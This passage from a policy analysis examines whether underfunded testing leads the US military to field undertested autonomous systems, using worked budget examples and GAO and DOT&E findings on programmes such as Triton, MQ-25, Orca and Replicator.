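In the invented budget, a fully tested release costs about $4.1 million, including a quarter of the simulator's yearly upkeep. If the Navy requested money per release, a committee that wanted to cut $4 million would know it was giving up roughly one release. The Army's data collection suggests that programmes can keep the necessary records. If every release had the same price, however, the manager could save money by combining several changes in one release, which would make it harder for engineers to trace a new fault to its cause. Separate prices for full and reduced test campaigns would reduce that incentive.

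A funded monitoring plan would name the people who check the boat's performance, the result that triggers a test, and the money that pays for it. Suppose the boat misidentifies 2 per cent of vessels when it enters service. Each month, analysts compare 500 of its identifications with recordings and raise an alarm if they find 16 or more errors. If the error rate has doubled to 4 per cent, they have about an 85 per cent chance of raising the alarm that month. At an invented $20 each, the checks cost $120,000 a year.

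The plan also needs a reserve, since without one the Navy could detect a problem through monitoring but could not pay for a response. Even when nothing has changed, the monitoring rule produces a false alarm in about 5 per cent of months, so analysts should check a second sample before they spend $3.1 million on trials.

Under one possible rule, the Navy would approve a model's training and testing budgets together, and no boat would receive the model until testers had reported. A manager who could not afford the tests would have to say so before the release. But the manager might respond by leaving an old model in service, which can also become dangerous as conditions change. The rule therefore works best alongside monitoring, which can show when keeping the old model has become the greater risk.

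### Urgent fixes

The main objection to the last rule is that it would delay urgent repairs. Suppose an enemy repaints its attack boats, and the patrol boat now fails on 1 in 5 missions against them. Engineers retrain the model in three days. A full test campaign, at five live missions a day, would take another 30 days, and sailors would have to rely on software known to be faulty until it ended.

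One option is to restrict the boat immediately, for example by having a person confirm every identification. This needs no new software, but it may require more operators than the fleet has.

The Navy could also agree in advance to use the reduced test campaign, at about $750,000, in emergencies. Its 30 live missions, all against repainted boats, would take six days. They could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10, which is weak evidence for a normal release but enough to show that the new model handles this threat better than the old one. The simulated missions could check whether the retraining had damaged anything else. If a release still caused trouble, the fleet could return to the previous model, provided the Navy had kept it and the contract allowed its use.

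An emergency release would still need the rest of its evidence. Before sending it out, the Navy could set aside $2.4 million for the other 120 live missions and set the approval to expire after perhaps 60 days. If nobody had run the missions by then, the boats would go back to restricted use. Having the money ready would also speed up the response, because the managing office would not have to find funds during the emergency.

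Managers might start calling ordinary releases urgent to avoid the full test campaign. If the Navy reported how many emergency releases it made each year and how many later completed their tests, Congress could see whether this was happening.

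## Whether underfunded testing puts undertested autonomy into service

Money for testing can disappear at many points between the first estimate and the last software release, but this does not prove that troops receive undertested autonomous systems as a result. Four things would have to be true:

- Programmes have less money for verification than the work needs.
- The shortage makes them test less.
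- Officials field the system anyway, instead of delaying it.
- This happens across many programmes, not just in a few.

If 70 per cent of programmes were short of test money, 70 per cent of those tested less because of it, and 70 per cent of those fielded the system anyway, all three steps would occur in only 34 per cent of programmes. Evidence that one step occurred also does not show that the next one did. A programme that postpones a test may still run it before fielding, and a production contract can come years before the first delivery.

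### Why a manager might skip a worthwhile test

Much of the claim's plausibility comes from incentives. In an example with invented figures, the patrol boat's manager can buy an extra $20 million of testing before the boats enter service. The testing would reduce the chance of a $1 billion failure from 10 per cent to 4 per cent. Such a failure might be a fault that forces the Navy to withdraw the whole fleet. The programme's budget would bear only a fifth of the loss, and the fleet, the repair yards and later programmes would bear the rest.

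| | Whole Pentagon | Manager's budget |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without the test | $100 million | $20 million |
| Average loss with the test | $40 million | $8 million |
| Saving from the test | $60 million | $12 million |
| Cost of the test | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | $40 million gain | $8 million loss |

The Pentagon should want the test, but a manager who looks only at the programme's budget will skip it. The manager comes out ahead only if

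share of the loss × fall in the chance of failure × size of the loss > cost of the test

With these figures, the manager's share would have to exceed one-third. Alternatively, a central account could pay $8 million of the cost, so that the manager would lose nothing by testing.

The incentive to test is weaker still if some failures would appear after the manager had moved to another post. If half would, the saving that matters to the manager falls from $12 million to $6 million. The test also has a 6 per cent chance of preventing the failure, and if the repair then costs the programme $100 million, the average cost of testing rises by $6 million. The manager's expected loss rises from $8 million to $14 million, while the Pentagon still gains $34 million.

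This model leaves out at least three things, one of which is career risk. A manager who fears blame for a disaster might pay for the test, but only if they counted that blame as equal to another $133 million of loss. A manager whose superiors care mainly about the delivery date has even less reason to test.

The calculation also omits independent approval. Suppose an outside office might reject the test plan if the manager skips the test, and the resulting delay would cost the programme $40 million. A 20 per cent chance of rejection would then cancel the manager's $8 million advantage from skipping. Cuts to the operational test office could therefore change what managers do even in programmes it never reviews, because managers would expect less scrutiny.

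Finally, the model leaves out the cost of delay. In wartime, it is easy to imagine six months without the boats costing the forces more than $40 million in lost ships or lives. If the test would take that long and the losses would be that high, the Pentagon as a whole should skip it too.

The calculation explains how a sensible manager could cut a worthwhile test. Finding out whether managers often do so requires the records of actual programmes.

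### Programmes that ran short

The best-documented shortage concerns the Over-The-Horizon Weapon System, which fires anti-ship missiles from Navy ships and which few people would call autonomous. DOT&E reports that funding shortfalls and the Navy's decision to give test equipment to a Marine Corps project kept delaying the system's tests. The Navy is still seeking money for five sled tests, which would show whether the warhead survives hitting a ship and explodes inside it. DOT&E does not have enough data to judge how lethal the missile is, yet the Navy already uses the system on one class of warship.

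DOT&E does not blame the fielding on the shortage, although this case involved a shortage, delayed testing and a weapon in service. The system filled what the office calls "a critical warfighting gap", so the Navy had a reason to field it early whatever the test budget. Three live firings in fiscal year 2021 had also suggested that it could work.

By contrast, a funding shortage delayed the next upgrade to the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, rather than sending it out untested. GAO reports that the upgrade will reach the fleet in March 2029, 18 months late. The programme said it could not keep to its earlier plan because it had received less development money than expected in fiscal year 2024.

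Other programmes went without digital tools. Officials on the MQ-25, an uncrewed refuelling aircraft, said limited funding was one obstacle to building a full digital twin. Navy officials said that adding one to Orca, an uncrewed submarine, would have required a contract change and more money. Budgets therefore affect how programmes gather evidence, but a programme without a digital twin can still test thoroughly by other means.

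Showing that funding falls below need in general is harder, because nobody has published how much testing any of these systems needs. Directive 3000.09 sets no failure rate or confidence level. An auditor can identify an unfunded test in a plan, as with the missile sleds, but cannot say whether a fully funded plan included enough testing. A programme could therefore pay for every test in its plan and still field undertested software.

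### Six uncrewed programmes

No published account of the following six programmes cites a shortage of test money as the reason for a decision to field or produce a system, and none gives a separate figure for testing.

| System | Decision | Testing at that point | Money disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triton | 11 aircraft of the current version deployed by early 2026 | Operational testing unfinished | $1.2 billion for software |
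| MQ-25 | Production approved in May 2026 | First flight one month earlier | $562 million for the first production contract |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | Manufacturers chosen in June 2026 | Software supplier undecided | $1.4 billion requested for development in 2027 |
| Orca | First prototype delivered in September 2025 | Sea trials to finish before fielding | Software cost unknown |
| Medium uncrewed surface vessel | Buying plans still in draft in January 2026 | Companies must pass tests to qualify | $2.1 billion from Congress |
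| Replicator | Thousands of drones promised by August 2025 | Accidents in 2025 trials | About $1 billion sought over two years |

Triton comes closest to supporting the claim. In September 2025 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Navy had deployed the aircraft with unresolved technical problems that could prevent some missions. GAO adds that the Navy did not expect to finish operational testing of the deployed version until May 2026, eight months later than previously planned. The programme attributed the delay mainly to correcting software faults and obtaining accreditation for a test range.

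The Navy put Triton, an uncrewed aircraft, into service without sufficient testing, but the known causes of the insufficient testing are faulty software and a range that was not ready. The operational test office had also published a report on Triton's early fielding in May 2025, so officials had some independent evidence when they deployed it. Triton carries sensors but no weapons. It is not clear from the public findings whether the faults involved its autonomy.

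The MQ-25 shows why a production decision is a poor substitute for a fielding decision. The aircraft first flew in April 2026, and the Navy approved production in May. In September the Navy signed a $562 million fixed-price contract with incentives with Boeing (Giangreco, *US Navy, Boeing ink first MQ-25A Stingray production contract*, 2026). The money buys three aircraft and some parts for later ones (Seapower, *Navy Awards First Production Contract for MQ-25A Stingray*, 2026).

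Developmental testing of the MQ-25 should end in early 2028 and cyber testing in October 2028. Shephard's *US Navy’s MQ-25 Stingray approaches carrier-integration tests* puts the first production deliveries in 2029. If those dates hold, the Navy will order the aircraft before testing ends but receive them afterwards. A serious fault would force Boeing to change three aircraft during or after construction, a much smaller risk than the Pentagon took with the F-35.

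MQ-25 programme officials also told GAO that they had postponed the production decision until after the first flight. They expect the aircraft to enter service two and a half years later than planned, and blame difficulties in building the first test aircraft and qualifying parts. A strike at Boeing's St. Louis factory added an estimated seven months to the test aircraft's production. More test money would not have solved these problems.

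However, its costs are difficult to see. The programme reports software costs of $194 million, or 1.2 per cent of the total acquisition cost. Officials said the fixed-price development contract had kept them from seeing what the aircraft actually cost to build. An outsider cannot tell from these figures whether Boeing spent a lot or a little on testing the software.

The Air Force committed itself to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed jets, before it knew whose software would fly them in combat. *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to build first CCA drone wingmen* (Mehta and Marrow, 2026) reports that on 17 June 2026 the Air Force chose two companies to build the jets, while Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were still competing to supply the autonomy software. *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen* (Novelly, 2026) differs,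 putting six other companies in the software contest.

The flight record was also short. Anduril's prototype first flew at the end of October 2025 (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*), less than eight months before the choice. *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026, the first aircraft from Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line and General Atomics had started manufacturing its own.

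This sequence may be sensible. Aircraft take longer to build than software takes to install, and a longer competition gives the Air Force more time to compare products. The Air Force requested more money for 2027 to develop the aircraft than to buy them, and the operational test office had them on its oversight list in September 2025. But squadrons may receive finished jets and want to fly them before anyone has tested the final combination of aircraft and software. The Air Force has not disclosed the programme's total cost or how many jets it will order, so outsiders will struggle to judge whether the test campaign is large enough.

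The Navy's Orca project provides evidence on both sides. It began in fiscal year 2017 to obtain an uncrewed submarine that could lay mines, and has run about five years late because of problems with materials and with the pressure vessels that protect equipment at depth. In September 2025 the Navy accepted the first prototype before all the promised items were ready, so that it could start testing at sea. It plans to complete sea demonstrations and training before fielding the vehicles.

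Boeing adapted the software from an earlier vehicle and developed it with its own research money, so the programme cannot report what the software cost. GAO found that the Navy had no licences for data rights, could not inspect the software, and depended on Boeing to change it. Government testers could observe what the vehicle did but could not examine why. A bigger test budget would have helped only if the Navy had spent it on those rights, which it now intends to buy.

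Congress provided $2.1 billion for the medium uncrewed surface vessel in July 2025, almost a year before Navy officials expected approval of the programme's first cost estimate, schedule and requirements. The Navy wants companies to prove their vessels' autonomy and performance before allowing them to compete. That would move much of the early testing cost to the companies, which would presumably recover it through their prices. Officials later described a $4.3 billion plan under which industry would have up to 65 vessels for lease by fiscal year 2031, or about $66 million each.

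It is too early to say whether those vessels will be undertested. The Navy requires companies to pass tests before it chooses them, which is evidence against undertesting. But the Navy's cyber security plans may not be approved until January 2028, and the operational test office's September 2025 oversight list does not include the vessel.

Replicator had the tightest deadline. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, but it reportedly had only hundreds by the deadline. In August 2025 Reuters described two accidents during Navy trials of small drone boats. The Defense Innovation Unit, which managed Replicator, had acquired technology for the boats. In one accident, a boat stalled and another ran into it. In the other, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the craft towing it. Reuters attributed both accidents to a mix of software failures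 and human error.

These reports are weak evidence for the claim because trials are meant to reveal faults. The public reports don't establish that the Navy then sent the same boats to the fleet without repairing and re-testing them, or that someone had cut earlier tests that would have caught the faults. Either would support the claim. The missed deadline suggests that pressure for speed did not remove every obstacle to fielding, though the delay could be due to slow manufacturing rather than caution.

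### Immature technology and the middle tier

The middle tier pathway has a five-year limit and fewer reviews, so it should be a good place to find rushed systems. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it from 2018 to 2025 started with immature technologies. GAO normally counts a technology as mature at level 7 on a nine-level readiness scale, when engineers have demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions. Some of the 18 started at level 3 or 4. Another 11 programmes had not identified their critical technologies when they began, and the Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme took seven years to identify its own.

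Most of the cases GAO describes resulted in delay. Of eight programmes still on the pathway, seven need to develop their technologies further before they can provide a usable weapon. The Navy's air-launched hypersonic missile programme left the pathway early without delivering a usable weapon. The Air Force's project to fit new engines to the B-52 bomber is now expected to take 14 years from its start on the pathway to its first usable aircraft.

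Officials began these programmes with too little knowledge, but the weapons did not reach the troops, so the programmes only partly fit an account of rushed fielding. A technology can be too immature to field even when buyers are impatient, as with a missile that cannot fly. Immaturity may not stop learning-based software in the same way, because a poorly trained model will usually run and produce plausible answers. A programme could therefore deliver it without knowing how often it fails.

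One middle tier programme, the Navy's improved lightweight torpedo, the MK 54 MOD 2, could still follow the path that critics fear. The Navy plans to build the first production hardware while it continues to develop the software, which the programme office says will save two years. GAO warns that the Navy may struggle to obtain a submarine as a target for the operational demonstration, and that producing torpedoes based on limited or outdated test data could lead to redesign.

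The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, entered the pathway with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and moved to full-rate production within five years. It is a crewed aircraft based on a design that had flown for decades, so its success is better evidence for starting with proven technology than for a large test budget. The Pentagon has agreed with GAO's recommendation that fast programmes should start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately.

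The figure of 18 in 40 is easy to misuse because it measures technical readiness at the start of a programme, not funding for testing, the amount of testing or the state of a weapon when it reached the troops. GAO's sample also consists mainly of expensive conventional programmes, such as missiles, satellites and aircraft upgrades.

### Other reasons for early fielding

Urgency can put a weapon into service early even when testing has enough money. One example is the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which resembles an autonomous weapon more closely than most missiles do because it uses its own sensors to locate and identify its target after launch. It grew out of an urgent request from the Pacific Fleet in 2008. The Navy fielded the current version in November 2023 but did not begin collecting data for its initial operational test until July 2024.

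DOT&E reports that the Navy attempted a live-warhead test in July 2024 but did not collect the data it needed, and that testers have so far fired the missile only in benign weather and without realistic enemy defences. DOT&E does not list a lack of money among the reasons for these gaps. The Navy had a classified assessment from the office seven months before fielding the missile, and it continued testing afterwards, firing seven missiles at a moving ship in March 2025. Its leaders seem to have decided that a partly tested missile was better than none.

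Shortages of ships, ranges and people can limit testing too. In fiscal year 2025, bad weather and problems with the ship prevented the Navy from testing an electronic warfare system aboard the destroyer *Mason*. Tests of the next version slipped because another destroyer was not available. Another $10 million for either programme would not have changed the weather or made a ship available. Most of the programmes that GAO surveyed also reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most had not replaced the staff they lost.

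This explanation partly overlaps with the original claim. Ranges and testers are scarce partly because somebody decided years ago not to pay for more. To that extent, underfunding does reduce testing, but the shortfall is in the budget of a range or a service rather than that of the programme under test. A study of programme budgets alone would miss it.

Leaders may also accept the risk deliberately. Hegseth said that he wanted more acquisition risk in order to reduce operational risk, and a smaller test budget would be a natural part of that policy. Officials would then cut the test budget because they had already decided to field a system early without running all the tests, whereas the claim assumes that the underfunding comes first. Restoring the money would change little unless they also changed that decision.

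Cheap, expendable systems may need less proof. In the incentive example, a test that costs $20 million and lowers the chance of failure by six percentage points is worthwhile only if the failure would cost more than $333 million. Suppose each drone in a fleet costs $50,000 and a faulty model would make them all useless. With 1,000 drones, the failure would cost $50 million. The test would prevent an average loss of $3 million, less than its own cost, so the Pentagon should skip it. With 10,000 drones, the failure would cost $500 million and the test would prevent an average loss of $30 million, so it is worth buying.

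A low price is a better reason for lighter testing of a small batch than of the mass purchases the Pentagon now plans. Drones that run the same model can all fail in the same way on the same day, unlike drones that suffer separate mechanical faults. A $50,000 drone that attacks a friendly vessel or a fishing boat could also cost far more than the whole drone fleet, and Directive 3000.09 does not exempt cheap weapons from testing.

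### How widely the pattern extends

The broadest evidence comes from the operational test office's own judgements. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E assessed whether the testing behind 26 evaluations had been adequate:

| Judgement | Evaluations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | 16 | 62% |
| Partly adequate | 6 | 23% |
| Not adequate | 4 | 15% |

Testing fell short in ten of the 26 evaluations. Incomplete testing is common among major weapons, but DOT&E found the results comparable to those of the previous nine years, so there is no sign of a sudden decline. The year ended only four months after Hegseth's order to shrink the office, too soon for most effects to appear.

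DOT&E's explanations include early fielding without operational tests, test articles that differed from the fielded version, poor simulations, too little data and limits at the test ranges. DOT&E does not list lack of money as a separate cause, but it could contribute to several of the others. For example, a simulation might be poor because the programme could not afford to validate it or because its engineers made mistakes.

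The office judged four of 11 systems operationally effective in 2025, or 36 per cent, compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the drop could be chance. If the true rate were still 53 per cent, four or fewer of 11 would pass about a fifth of the time. On suitability, which includes reliability, three of 13 passed, or 23 per cent, compared with 48 per cent before. If that rate had not changed, a result that low would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The share judged survivable rose from 30 per cent to 50 per cent. These figures do not separate autonomous systems from the rest.

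Even a strong pattern would not settle what caused it. Audits can show that two things occur together, such as thin test budgets and early fielding, but a third factor may produce both. Imagine 100 programmes, half of them urgent. Urgent programmes are often short of test money because they begin quickly, and commanders often field them early because they need them. Suppose that within each group the test budget makes no difference at all to the fielding decision:

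| | Short of test money | Fully funded |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 24 of 40 fielded early | 6 of 10 fielded early |
| Not urgent | 1 of 10 fielded early | 4 of 40 fielded early |
| All programmes | 25 of 50 (50%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Sixty per cent of urgent programmes and 10 per cent of the others field their systems early, whatever their funding. A larger share of underfunded programmes are urgent, so an auditor who saw only the bottom row would find that underfunded programmes field early two and a half times as often as the rest. Immature technology could mislead an auditor in the same way, because it can use up the test budget and also leave faults in the finished weapon.

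To separate these causes, an analyst would need to compare programmes of similar urgency and technical maturity but with different test budgets. For each programme, the analyst would have to know which tests were planned, which were completed, how much test funding was cut, and what evidence existed when the system was fielded. The public record on the six uncrewed programmes falls far short of this and does not even include the cost of testing.

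The programmes that outsiders can study may also be unrepresentative. GAO's totals leave out classified programmes, which it says account for a substantial part of the military departments' spending. The public also knows little about the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose director declined to discuss particular programmes. Testing in secret programmes could be worse, because fewer outsiders can object to a weak plan, or better, if those programmes get money more easily. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require independent oversight of classified programmes too, and whether the operational test office needs more secure workspace to carry it out.
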